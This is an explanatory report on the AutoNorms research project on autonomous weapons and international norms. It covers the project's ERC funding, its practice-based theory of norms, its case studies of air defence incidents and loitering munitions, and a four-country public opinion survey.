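# The AutoNorms project on autonomous weapons and international norms: founding, funding and research design, 2020–2025

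## How the project began and what it was funded to do

AutoNorms was a five-year research project on autonomous weapons and the international norms that govern the use of force. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, led it from August 2020 to July 2025 at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark, in Odense. The European Research Council (ERC), through which the European Union funds basic research, gave it a grant of €1,499,759. Bode and her team asked whether states change what counts as an acceptable use of force by designing weapons with autonomous functions, training people to operate them and using them, even when diplomats haven't agreed to any change.

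### Autonomous weapons, norms and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input. States have automated parts of targeting for decades in air defence systems, counter-drone systems and guided missiles, according to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the AutoNorms team's progress report in CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, are a more recent example, and both sides have used them in the war in Ukraine.

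Governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, compared the American and British definitions. The US Department of Defense uses the term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It classes weapons that engage targets a human has already selected as "semi-autonomous", but barely defines selection, so critics see little difference between the two. The British Ministry of Defence reserves "autonomous" for a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction". Bode and Huelss thought this arguably excluded the near-term problem by definition. A state that adopted the British wording could support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it owns.

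The AutoNorms project defines a norm as a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, whether or not anyone has written it into law. The behaviour only has to seem appropriate to the people who hold the norm. In an interview with Ruigrok (2026) in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode gives the example of slavery, which was once a norm.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular arms. One of its protocols banned blinding lasers pre-emptively, which offers a precedent for acting early. After three informal meetings of experts, the treaty's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, which first met in November 2017. By then, according to Bode and Huelss, 22 countries wanted a pre-emptive legal ban on autonomous weapons,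 but they included none of the major developers.

Two years later the talks had moved only a little. In a late-night session in August 2019, the experts agreed on most of a report but, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recounts, left the annual meeting of member states to decide how many days they would get for further work. Ninety-one countries attended that meeting in November, and most of those that spoke wanted the experts to continue until the treaty's review conference at the end of 2021, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). The member states gave the group ten days in 2020 and, provisionally, ten to twenty in 2021 to explore "possible recommendations on options".

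The states also adopted eleven guiding principles. Article 36 (2019), an organisation that campaigns on weapons, pointed out that ten of them had already been put forward by the end of 2018. The one added over the following year concerned human-machine interaction, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (2019) welcomed it.

*Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, Bode's outline of the new project, reported that after the August 2019 session support was growing for negotiating a regulatory framework, especially among states of the Global South, but that the states developing AWS opposed it. It also reported that nearly everyone wanted to keep "meaningful human control" over the selection and attack of targets. Bode's project started from the problem that nobody had settled what this phrase required in operation.

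### The argument Bode and Huelss made at Kent

Bode's interest in autonomous weapons began with armed drones. According to her University of Southern Denmark staff profile, she first wanted to know how having drones changed the way states use force, for instance in the targeted killing of terrorist suspects. She received her doctorate from the University of Tübingen in 2013, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Tokyo, and joined the University of Kent as a lecturer in 2015. There she worked with Hendrik Huelss, a postdoctoral researcher, and in February 2018 the two published the article from which AutoNorms grew.

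Bode and Huelss criticised constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that shared ideas, including norms, shape what states want and do. Constructivists had written a great deal about where norms come from, but Bode and Huelss argued that since the late 1990s this work had looked almost exclusively at open debate, in which campaigners make a case, governments negotiate, and a norm results, often as law. Constructivists had studied nuclear weapons in this way.

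Lawyers studying autonomous weapons asked whether the weapons could tell civilians from combatants and use force proportionately, and whether anyone could be held accountable for mistakes. Ethicists asked whether a machine should ever be allowed to decide to kill. Both groups judged the weapons by standards they treated as fixed, but Bode and Huelss thought those standards could change as armies developed and used the weapons.

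They distinguished two kinds of norm to explain how this happens. Fundamental norms, such as human rights or non-proliferation, concern what is morally or legally right. Procedural norms, such as efficiency, concern what works well in an organisation. A procedural norm can give a fundamental norm new content, or promote a different standard that people later see as the right way of doing things.

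In air defence, for example, a computer picks out an incoming object and proposes an attack, which a human supervisor must approve or reject. Bode told Ruigrok that the supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds, hardly enough to check the target independently. Designers and commanders accept the arrangement because speed matters. If crews then train on it for years and it comes to seem normal, it can serve as an answer when diplomats ask what human control means. Bode and Huelss cite a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that shows how broad the term can be. Its five levels of human supervisory control range from a person deliberating over a specific target to a program that chooses the target and gives a person limited time to veto the attack.

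The article was a proposal, described in its own text as the outline of a research programme. It listed weapons in development or service, including an Israeli loitering munition, a South Korean sentry gun and a swarm of 103 small American drones. The list is good evidence that several states were automating more of what weapons do, but much weaker evidence that any government had come to regard reduced human control as *appropriate*. States may buy fast weapons simply because they are useful. Ruling out that explanation takes evidence from each country about how engineers, officers and officials understand what they are doing, and the article had little of that.

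Bode and Huelss had a reason to hurry, because binding rules may be harder to agree on later if working standards form out of public view while diplomats are still arguing over definitions. States can use a weapon for decades before they negotiate a convention on it, as they did with landmines, an example Bode gave Ruigrok.

Bode already had some funding to pursue the question. According to a later version of her University of Southern Denmark staff page, *Ingvild Bode*, she led a project on lethal autonomous weapons and international norms for the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust from February 2018 to July 2021. That project overlapped with the first year of AutoNorms.

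### The grant

An ERC Starting Grant funds a researcher who is setting up a first independent team. The European Research Council's *ERC Work Programme 2019* (2018) set the terms for Bode's round. Applicants needed a doctorate from 2012 to 2016, with allowances for circumstances such as parental leave and illness, so Bode's from 2013 qualified. They could propose any topic, and panels of scholars judged the proposals on scientific excellence alone. A winner could receive up to €1.5 million over five years, plus up to €500,000 for exceptional costs such as major equipment or a move to Europe.

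The money formally goes to a host institution, which must engage the researcher for the whole project and let her direct it. She must spend at least half her working time on the project. The ERC reimburses direct costs in full and adds a flat 25% for overheads. If that rate applied to all of AutoNorms's direct costs, the grant left about €1.2 million for the research itself, or some €240,000 a year. The grant is a maximum, because the ERC pays only for costs the project actually incurs. The research also had to focus exclusively on civil applications, a condition AutoNorms presumably met because it studied weapons but did not develop any.

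The call, ERC-2019-STG, was due to close on 17 October 2018, eight months after the Kent article came out. The European Research Council (ERC) announced 408 winners, about 13% of applicants, on 3 September 2019 in *EU awards grants worth €621 million to early-career researchers* (2019). Bode's proposal, "Transforming Norms Research through Practices: Weaponised Artificial Intelligence, Norms, and Order", had gone to panel SH2, in the social sciences and humanities. The ERC's *ERC Starting Grants 2019* (2019) lists other SH2 winners who worked on carbon pricing, European fundamental-rights law and data-driven local government in China. Bode's grant, number 852123, was €241 below the standard maximum.

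Bode applied while she was still at Kent, where she had become a senior lecturer in 2018, but named Southern Denmark as the host. ERC rules allow applicants to choose a host institution where they do not yet work. In the university's announcement, *European grant for political scientist*, Jørgensen (2019) described the award as the first ERC grant to a department in the Faculty of Business and Social Sciences. The ERC warned in that round that British hosts could lose their funding if the United Kingdom left the EU without an agreement on the matter. It is unclear whether this influenced Bode. In her project outline, she mentions only that she transferred to Denmark after winning the grant.

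The ERC's figure for the grant is €1,499,759. Jørgensen put it at "DKK 1.1 million", which cannot be right, since that is only about €147,000. Her article also converts the €13.4 million total for nine Danish projects to almost 100 million kroner. At that rate Bode's grant is worth roughly DKK 11 million, so the decimal point was probably misplaced. The nine grants average about €1.49 million each, which also supports the ERC's figure.

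Sources also disagree by a month about the project's dates. Disconzi's web page *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, which reproduces early EU open data, gives 1 July 2020 to 30 June 2025. Bode's staff page gives August 2020 to July 2025, as does a speaker biography from October 2021 in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*. The team's progress report confirms that the project began in August 2020. It also dates the third reporting period from 1 August 2023 to 31 January 2025, which is eighteen months. If the first two periods were the same length, the project began on 1 August 2020. The July date was probably the plan when the university signed the agreement, and the start was delayed by a month. Both sets of dates give a planned duration of sixty months.

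### Three objectives

The Center for War Studies set out what the money was for in the University of Southern Denmark's *AutoNorms*. In plainer words than the original, the team was to:

1. work out how, and under what conditions, norms emerge and change in practices, meaning patterned ways of doing things in a social setting;
2. analyse how ideas of what is appropriate in automating the selection and attack of targets develop across four contexts (military, transnational political, dual-use and popular imagination) in China, Japan, Russia and the United States;
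3. investigate how the emerging norms on AWS will affect the international security order.

The project's largest claim was theoretical. In the grant abstract, which the EU publishes in CORDIS's *The role of AI in warfare*, Bode promised a "ground-breaking" approach that would study norms from the bottom up, and a model for studying uncertain technological change from AI more generally. She credited earlier scholarship with "excellent critical work" but objected that it tied norms too closely to international law and to what happens in negotiating forums.

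The country studies had to supply the evidence that the 2018 article lacked. Without the theory, the researchers could not have told a norm from a habit or a purchasing decision, and the studies would have amounted to a survey of weapons policy. The team later extended the studies to France and India.

The question about security order was the hardest to answer within five years. Bode reasoned that norms on the use of force are building blocks of international order, so a change in the norms should affect the order. To show this, the team would first have to establish that a norm had changed and then trace an effect on relations between states, while the weapons were still developing. In its progress report for the period to January 2025, six months before the project's planned end, the team wrote that it had concentrated on the theory and the country analysis, and that it still expected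 to evaluate the effects on the security order.

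## How the project studied norms through practices

Nobody can observe a norm directly. The AutoNorms researchers could study what people did with weapons, or read accounts of it, and infer what those people considered acceptable. They had to decide where to look, how to get evidence about what armies keep secret, and when a habit had become a norm.

### The four contexts

Bode described the four contexts of practice in July 2020, a month before the project started. Her example for the military context was the United States, where doctrine called for more autonomy in future weapons because machines react faster than people. Yet the US military had cancelled several programmes for such weapons because it was deeply reluctant to let machines decide to kill.

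The transnational political context covers public argument among states, UN bodies and campaigners, in Geneva and in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. In this context, Bode pointed to growing support for regulation at the August 2019 talks.

She chose self-driving cars for the dual-use context. Developers train them on fairly orderly highways, and even a change in the weather can make their driving hard to predict. An autonomous vehicle in urban combat would face far messier surroundings. Some people trust that a technical fix will be found, while others resist, as Google employees did when they protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

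The popular imagination context covers fiction, film and news images. Bode wrote that Western stories often have robots turn on their owners, whereas people in Japan tend to welcome robots in homes, hospitals and schools. She left open whether people comfortable with a robot in a care home would also accept an armed one.

The relevance of self-driving cars is similarly uncertain. An air defence drill directly concerns the use of force, but a car or a film matters to the project only if somebody can show that it influenced people who make decisions about weapons. In its progress report to January 2025, on CORDIS, the team said it had traced the UN positions of three states through the military, political and popular imagination contexts. It reported no comparable result for dual-use technology.

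### The five methods

Bode planned to combine a qualitative database of weapon systems, narrative interviews (in which people recount their work in their own terms), participant observation, visual analysis and public attitude surveys. She wanted to identify practices that are usually missing from written texts.

The database is the easiest of these to check, because the researchers published two catalogues that resemble it. The first describes 28 air defence systems and accompanies a report by Bode and Watts (2021), *Meaning-less Human Control*. Tom Watts was then a lecturer in politics at Hertfordshire University. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 loitering munitions and accompanies the report *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023).

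The catalogues probably served as the planned database. Bode and Watts call the first one "our database" in passing, and the ERC grant and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust helped pay for both reports. If so, the database was narrower than Bode's outline had suggested. It held 52 systems of two kinds, while the outline had also mentioned ground vehicles and stationary sentries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute already had a dataset of 381 weapon systems, 56 of them for air defence. Bode and Watts described fewer systems in more depth and followed their upgrades over time. That suited their question, since a yes-or-no code for autonomy records little about what the operator does.

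Interviews and observation are harder to trace. They contributed little to the project's best-developed case, air defence, because Bode and Watts relied on open sources and correspondence with specialists. Neither had watched air defence tests or operated the systems. Observation was easier in Geneva, where Bode had photographed the government experts in session in November 2017.

The published work closest to visual analysis is a chapter by Bode and Shimona Mohan on Indian narratives about weaponised AI, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Its title, "From the Reel to the Real", suggests that they drew partly on film. The team also carried out a public opinion survey.

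### The model

According to a conference abstract published by the British International Studies Association (BISA, 2021), air defence crews had over decades produced an "emerging, silent norm" of human control. In their book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss contrasted remotely controlled drones with weapons that use their own sensors to navigate and perhaps to find targets. They expected each step from remote control towards autonomy to move people further from the immediate decision to use force.

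A year later, Bode (2023) set out the full model in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, describing two processes that produce norms and asking what happens when they meet. The first is public argument among diplomats and campaigners. The second takes place wherever people design weapons, train crews and operate the equipment, mostly out of public view.

Bode and Huelss (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, explained how the hidden process can work. A designer has to write a target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon will treat as a target. Armies don't want to miss an incoming missile, so the designer makes the profile broad, but it then also takes in more things that aren't missiles. The designer has made a choice about acceptable risk that no diplomat has discussed. Bode told Ruigrok that there are limits to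 what anyone can change once a system is in use.

Crews then work with the weapon for years, and the arrangement becomes ordinary. Bode and Huelss distinguish what is ordinary ("normality") from what people consider right ("normativity"). Scholars usually assume that people first agree on a norm, which then shapes ordinary behaviour. Bode and Huelss argue that ordinary behaviour can also shape norms, because people who have always done a thing one way come to regard it as the proper way.

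Software can also define what is normal. In a programme called Skynet, the US National Security Agency searched mobile phone records for unusual movements that might point to terrorists. The programme singled out an Al Jazeera journalist, apparently because his reporting trips looked abnormal. People still decided whether to kill in such programmes, but an algorithm had influenced whom they looked at.

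Public debate about a weapon often starts late. Diplomats took up landmines, for example, only in the 1970s. By then, users of the weapon already have a working standard, and the model describes how participants in the debate can respond to it. They can criticise the standard, which Bode and Huelss consider the most likely route to change, or they can endorse or ignore it. They can also write new rules. If some states reject those rules, two standards compete, as with the two main treaties on nuclear weapons.

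Bode found little criticism in Geneva of weapons with autonomous functions that are already in service. Some participants ignored these weapons, while others held up the way states use them as "best practices". Others excluded them from the debate, arguing that they have human operators and so aren't AWS. The researchers were trying to change this. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged the British government to acknowledge that such weapons are already in widespread use and to learn from how states operate them.

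A norm of this kind isn't law. Customary international law requires a general practice that states accept as law. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, noted that the practices she studies are too uneven to meet this standard, that states don't consistently claim a legal rule supports them, and that some are hidden. She argued that they can still affect the law indirectly, because the rules on force are open to interpretation and a familiar practice can shape how they are interpreted.

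### Air defence as the main case

Bode and Watts published the air defence study two years before the model appeared, and Bode and Huelss say their empirical work on weapons informed the theory. The air defence case therefore illustrates the model but can't independently confirm it.

Air defence systems detect, track and intercept aircraft and missiles. At least 89 militaries have them. The catalogue covers 28 systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are for close-in defence, eleven for defending an area and six for stopping ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts wanted the sample to cover these types, the leading developers and the period since the 1970s. They also deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners. Only two systems came from China and none from Japan, though both countries were in the project's original plan.

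In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system can detect a target and fire at it within limits set by people, while the operator watches and can abort. Bode and Watts recorded how quickly each system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how little a person can contribute. Five of the close-in systems reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

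These figures describe what the machine can do, and crews may often have longer. Bode and Watts therefore also examined four sets of accidents.

| Incident | System | Deaths | Time to decide | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Aegis | 290 | About four minutes | Human decision to fire |
| Two allied jets, Iraq, March and April 2003 | Patriot | 3 | About a minute in the first case | Automatic |
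| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds | Unclear, probably manual |

The Patriot shootings fit the argument best. The system's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the jet did not answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft. Trainers had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. The US Army had become so confident in automatic mode that it had reduced its crews' training and experience. It knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but treated this as a fault that needed a technical fix and did not warn the operators. About a week later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F-18. These were two of the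 system's eleven engagements in the campaign.

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake in 1988. Aegis showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending. The software had also changed the aircraft's track number without the captain's knowledge, which made matters worse. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data and didn't fire.

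The two later airliner shootdowns offer less evidence about automation. The Buk launcher that hit the Malaysian aircraft was apparently working without its usual command and radar vehicles. In Iran, the operator tried to get authorisation from his superiors but couldn't reach them. Iranian officials said he had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts thought the system was more likely in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would hardly have confused them.

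Only the Patriot shootings clearly involved automatic mode, and lack of time can't explain every case. Bode and Watts reply that the operator's job is very hard in either mode. An operator has to know how the system chooses targets, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output. Automation makes all of this harder, because a person who mostly monitors a screen loses practice and may not notice when something is wrong. This explanation of why operators fail is convincing, but the study doesn't show how often they fail, since it has no comparable sample of uneventful operations or of less automated systems.

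Bode and Watts inferred from these failures that states had tacitly accepted a norm that gave the operator a reduced role. Armed forces had known about the problems for years. They had adjusted displays and procedures, but they kept adding automation and never seriously reconsidered whether it was appropriate.

Their best evidence for acceptance is an American law that since 1987 has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal fire. Nobody has defined that phrase, and John Hawley, an army psychologist with long experience of Patriot, wrote that in practice a "warm body" at the control station was enough to satisfy the requirement. Practice gave the written rule its meaning, as the theory would predict.

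The second case was loitering munitions. According to the University of Southern Denmark, the report on them examined whether their development and use since the 1980s had affected social norms of human control. In a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bode and Watts (2023) argued that these weapons set problematic precedents and called for binding rules. Armed forces have used them in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, so the case extends the argument beyond shooting down incoming missiles.

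### Problems of access and inference

Armed forces don't publish most of what the project wanted to know. Bode and Watts could list a system's automatic functions but often couldn't tell when crews used them, because states keep their rules of engagement vague or secret. Information on Chinese systems was especially poor. Foreign researchers are also unlikely to be able to observe air defence exercises in China or Russia. Even public material is hard to interpret, because "autonomous" sometimes means only that a system can operate apart from a wider network.

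The researchers compared sources that have different reasons to distort the facts: manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, think-tank studies, news reports and earlier databases. They had specialists read drafts, and asked readers to treat the catalogue entries as indicative. Official inquiries into accidents gave them rare information about what happens inside the control room. Studying civilian technology may also help, because companies and universities publish far more about it than armies do about weapons. In their 2024 essay, Bode and Huelss also recommended interviews and participant observation to study hidden practices, and admitted that many scholars of norms know too little about how AI works.

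Comparing sources helps less when they all repeat a manufacturer's figure, and it doesn't correct the imbalance in the evidence. The law, the army psychologist and the most detailed inquiries come largely from the United States. For China, Bode and Watts had little evidence beyond the fact that it builds and exports such systems. This is weak evidence that Chinese officers consider a reduced human role *appropriate*, which matters because the claim is about an international norm.

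Even with better access, researchers couldn't be sure whether a habit is a norm. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that at today's speeds there was "no other answer" than to use AI. He may simply have been describing a necessity, but Bode's definition of a norm would still include his view, because it covers what people find functional or normal as well as what they find morally right. Such a wide definition makes norms easier to find but less informative. Bode and Huelss concede that researchers usually can't separate the normal from the normative in practice, which they would need to do to tell a norm from a habit.

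How people react when things go wrong can reveal a norm. After the Patriot shootings, the US military required crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. After shooting down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy began seven years of research and redesigned the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts regard such changes as repairs to an arrangement that nobody questioned. But the changes could also mean that officers never found the arrangement acceptable and kept trying to fix it. The obvious way to find out would be to interview crews and commanders.

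Public statements are firmer evidence. In a written answer to the British Parliament in 2014, Lord Astor of Hever treated Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as an exception to the practice of having a human acquire each target. He stressed that a human still had to authorise the weapon's release. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they target munitions, operate in fairly controlled surroundings and let a person override them.

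The campaigners' view conflicted with what Bode and Watts would argue a year later, but it had some merit. An operator has little to deliberate about when the target is an incoming rocket, and it may be enough that people decide where and when to switch the system on. Bode and Watts answered that limits of this kind can fail, as they did with Patriot. But the campaigners' judgement also supports the claim about norms, because even a group that wanted to ban autonomous weapons had found this arrangement acceptable.

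## Which countries were studied, and why the list changed

AutoNorms set out to study the United States, China, Japan and Russia, but it studied them very unevenly. It added France and India partway through because a polling company could not get permission to work in China and Russia.

### The original four

In her 2020 outline, Bode said she chose these countries mainly because she thought they were the most likely to influence norms on autonomous weapons, as they had either invested most heavily in weaponised AI or built the most advanced AI and robotics industries.

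Their governments also took different positions. The United States was the most open about wanting weapons with more autonomous functions. Russian manufacturers were reportedly developing such weapons too, while Russian diplomats questioned whether AWS existed. China was the only developer that might support a legal ban, though its definition of the weapons was unusual. Human Rights Watch (2019) counted it among 29 countries calling for a ban, with the qualification "use only".

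The project included Japan because of its robotics industry. In March 2019, Japan's ambassador, Nobushige Takamizawa, told the Geneva experts that the country had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to, according to the news report *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). He also mentioned "positive effects" of autonomous systems under human oversight. Bode described Japan's policy as "wait and see", but thought the government was becoming more open to legal regulation.

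Other countries could have met the same test. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) named Israel and the United Kingdom as key developers alongside China, Russia and the United States. Turkey was never on the AutoNorms list, although the article opens with a Turkish weapon, the Kargu-2 loitering munition. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2s had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya, and many journalists called this the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle. Nobody has confirmed that the weapons chose their own targets, and the manufacturer says an operator has to push a button.

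### How France and India came in

The team planned to survey public opinion in the original four countries and hired the polling company YouGov to do it. YouGov did not receive the legal approval it needed from the Chinese and Russian authorities, according to an endnote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024). The team chose France and India instead because both invest heavily in AI, take part in the Geneva debate and extend the comparison beyond the English-speaking world.

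The main text instead lists three criteria for choosing France, India, Japan and the United States, both for the survey and for "the wider research project". The countries had to be potential developers of weapons that use AI. They had to have taken an active part in the Geneva talks and, between them, hold a variety of positions on regulation. Their publics had to allow a comparison between English-language stories about AI, many of them American, and the stories of less surveyed countries.

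China and Russia meet the first two criteria at least as well as France and India do. A reader who skipped the endnotes would conclude that the team had chosen these four from the start. The criteria describe the countries fairly, but the endnote better explains how they came to be on the list.

The replacement also narrowed the range of policies in the sample. It removed the one major developer that professed to want a ban and one of the firmest opponents of any new rules, and it added no supporter of a treaty. According to the article, the United States and India oppose new international law on AWS, France is more moderate, and Japan has moved from "wait and see" to the American side.

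It is harder to judge how much the team lost by not polling in China and Russia. People there might have given guarded answers about their own country's weapons, particularly in Russia, which was ten months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine when the survey began.

### What the survey asked and found

YouGov surveyed representative samples of adults in December 2022 and January 2023: 508 in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. The survey had ten questions, five of them open-ended, and took most people three or four minutes. The University of Southern Denmark's ethics committee had approved the AutoNorms project, including the survey, under code 21/2141.

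Bode and colleagues wanted to know which stories about AI people recognised and whether those stories affected their views on regulation. They started from a catalogue by the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who had found eight recurring stories in some 300 mostly English-language works, and adapted four of them to weapons:

- Dominance: AI produces smarter weapons, which can attack people or protect them.
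- Uprising: a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators.
- Alienation: intelligent machines make people doubt what it means to be human.
- Gratification: AI offers people friendship, service and guardianship.

Most respondents in all four countries knew these stories. Dominance was the best known and most influential. According to Bode and Mohan's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, 395 of the 510 respondents in India recognised it, while 292 recognised gratification, the least familiar. In Japan, 34% said that none of the four stories had influenced their thinking. For India, the figure is 9% in the journal article and 5% in the chapter, although both draw on the same survey.

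When asked whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating weaponised AI, 57% of respondents in India, 51% in the United States and 39% in France said yes, while 51% in Japan were unsure. When then asked to explain how, 76% in Japan, 58% in France, 50% in India and 42% in the United States answered "don't know". Another 15% of the Indian answers were unusable. These included text pasted from websites and answers apparently written by an AI model.

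Bode and colleagues conclude that respondents in all four countries lean towards a negative view of AI and favour regulating it. The claim about regulation is weakly supported, because respondents were asked only whether popular culture had shaped their opinion of regulation, not whether they wanted it. The evidence therefore comes from what people volunteered in their explanations, and at most 24% of the Japanese sample and 35% of the Indian sample wrote anything that could count. Only one Indian respondent clearly opposed regulation, but hundreds gave no view.

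In their open answers, more than a quarter of the Indian respondents named films or other works from their own popular culture. A favourite was *Robot*, a 2010 Tamil film in which an android built for the Indian army becomes murderous after a rival scientist installs a malicious chip. Many Americans worried about the wrong people getting hold of AI, or about it malfunctioning, which led Bode and colleagues to suggest that the Terminator may influence public opinion less than people assume. French respondents often feared losing control of the technology. Several Japanese respondents simply wrote that they were against war.

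In 2020, Bode left open whether a public used to friendly robots would also accept armed ones. The Japanese respondents who gave a view seem not to accept them. When the survey asked what the four stories overlooked, only one Japanese response was favourable to weaponised AI, though 43% of the sample answered "don't know".

Bode and colleagues chose not to draw statistical or causal conclusions. They treated the answers as evidence of how people make sense of the subject, did not correlate them with age, sex or region, and said they did not aim to generalise. They acknowledged that some questions required a lot of introspection, since few people can say which film shaped their opinion of arms control. Survey research also suggests that East Asian respondents tend to avoid extreme answers, which may explain some of the uncertainty in Japan.

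This caution is sensible, but the main problem is interpreting the gap between 76% in Japan and 42% in the United States. People may tick "don't know" because they know little about the subject, are reluctant to commit themselves or want to finish the questionnaire. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since a random sample of about 500 people has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

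The uncertainty matters to campaigners because Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have cited polls by another company, Ipsos, to argue that autonomous weapons offend the "dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that protects people where no treaty covers the case. Bode and colleagues doubt that public opinion can support this argument when so many people know so little about the weapons. India is a further difficulty for the campaigners because it was the only country in the 2020 Ipsos poll where a majority (56%) supported autonomous weapons.

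### Uneven coverage

The team's main comparison of governments, published in 2023, covered China, Russia and the United States. Only one of the three was also in the survey. The last column of the table shows how many other titles on the project's CORDIS publication list name each country. A title that names two countries counts for both, and the Russian total includes a magazine article on drones in the invasion of Ukraine.

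| Country | 2020 plan | Opinion survey | 2023 comparison | Other titles naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Russia | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| France | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| India | No | Yes | No | 0 |

Bode and Mohan's chapter on India is missing from the list, so India did get a study of its own. France did not.

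Descriptions of the project differ on how many countries it covered. The University of Southern Denmark still listed the original four on a page last edited in October 2023, nine months after the survey. In its CORDIS progress report for the period to January 2025, the team listed six and said it would keep tracking norms in all of them, but it reported findings on the origins of national positions only for Russia, China and the United States. In her April 2026 account for the ERC, Ruigrok again gives the number as four. The team probably added France and India for the survey and never made them full cases.

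The project fell short of its plan most clearly on Japan. The country appears in only one title on the list, that of the survey article. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* contains a chapter on the Japanese debate, but it is by Bernhard Seidl of the University of Vienna, who was not on the AutoNorms team.

A proper study could have clarified what Japan wants. Bode wrote in 2020 that Japan was becoming more supportive of legal regulation, but the 2024 article groups it with the United States, which opposes new law. Both descriptions have some support. In June 2024 the Japanese government said that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons and that such weapons should not be approved internationally, as reported in Arab News Japan's *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It also wanted an active role in making international rules. Yet a paper from Japan's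 Ministry of Foreign Affairs relies on existing humanitarian law, which bars states from using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Japan may favour rules that mostly restate the law it already accepts.

### Russia, China and the United States

For these three countries, the team went beyond official positions and asked where they came from.

Russia has said throughout the Geneva talks that existing law is sufficient and that discussing new rules is premature because autonomous weapons are a future technology. Bode and colleagues point out that Russian delegates contradict themselves by wanting to keep existing weapons out of the debate while citing experience with them as proof that autonomy makes attacks more precise. The war in Ukraine has weakened the claim about precision. In July 2022 Russia said it had struck a meeting of Ukrainian officers in Vinnytsia with "high-precision"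 missiles, which hit a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians.

The team traced the Russian position to a pursuit of status. Russia's leaders think of their country as a great power that deserves an equal say in world affairs, and the Geneva forum suits them because it decides by consensus, which lets any state block a proposal. This helps explain why Russia opposes new limits even though it appears to lag behind the United States and China in military AI and might be expected to want limits on its rivals. But a government that only wanted a free hand to build weapons would find a veto just as useful and would vote the same way. The position has been stable, and the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes much the same Russian view four years after the full-scale invasion.

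China supports a ban only on a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons. Under its 2018 position paper, such a weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and teach itself abilities beyond what people expected, so a weapon with an off switch would not qualify. China is also developing uncrewed combat systems for land, sea and air, including loitering munitions that can reportedly locate and identify targets. AutoNorms team members who watched the Geneva talks noticed no great urgency in the Chinese delegation about getting a treaty.

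Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, trace China's ambiguous position to differences within the country. People working in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy have developed different ideas of how much control humans should keep, and these pull the national position in different directions. Zhang (2025), in *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, also studied how norms emerge in China's governance of AI. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), working outside the project, mapped the domestic debate through official, military and academic sources in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*. They regard China's ambiguity as strategic, a way of cooperating abroad without giving up anything on national security. The two accounts are compatible, since a government may find it convenient to leave a real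 disagreement unsettled. The difference matters to negotiators, who could hope to strengthen one side of a domestic argument but would find a deliberate strategy harder to shift.

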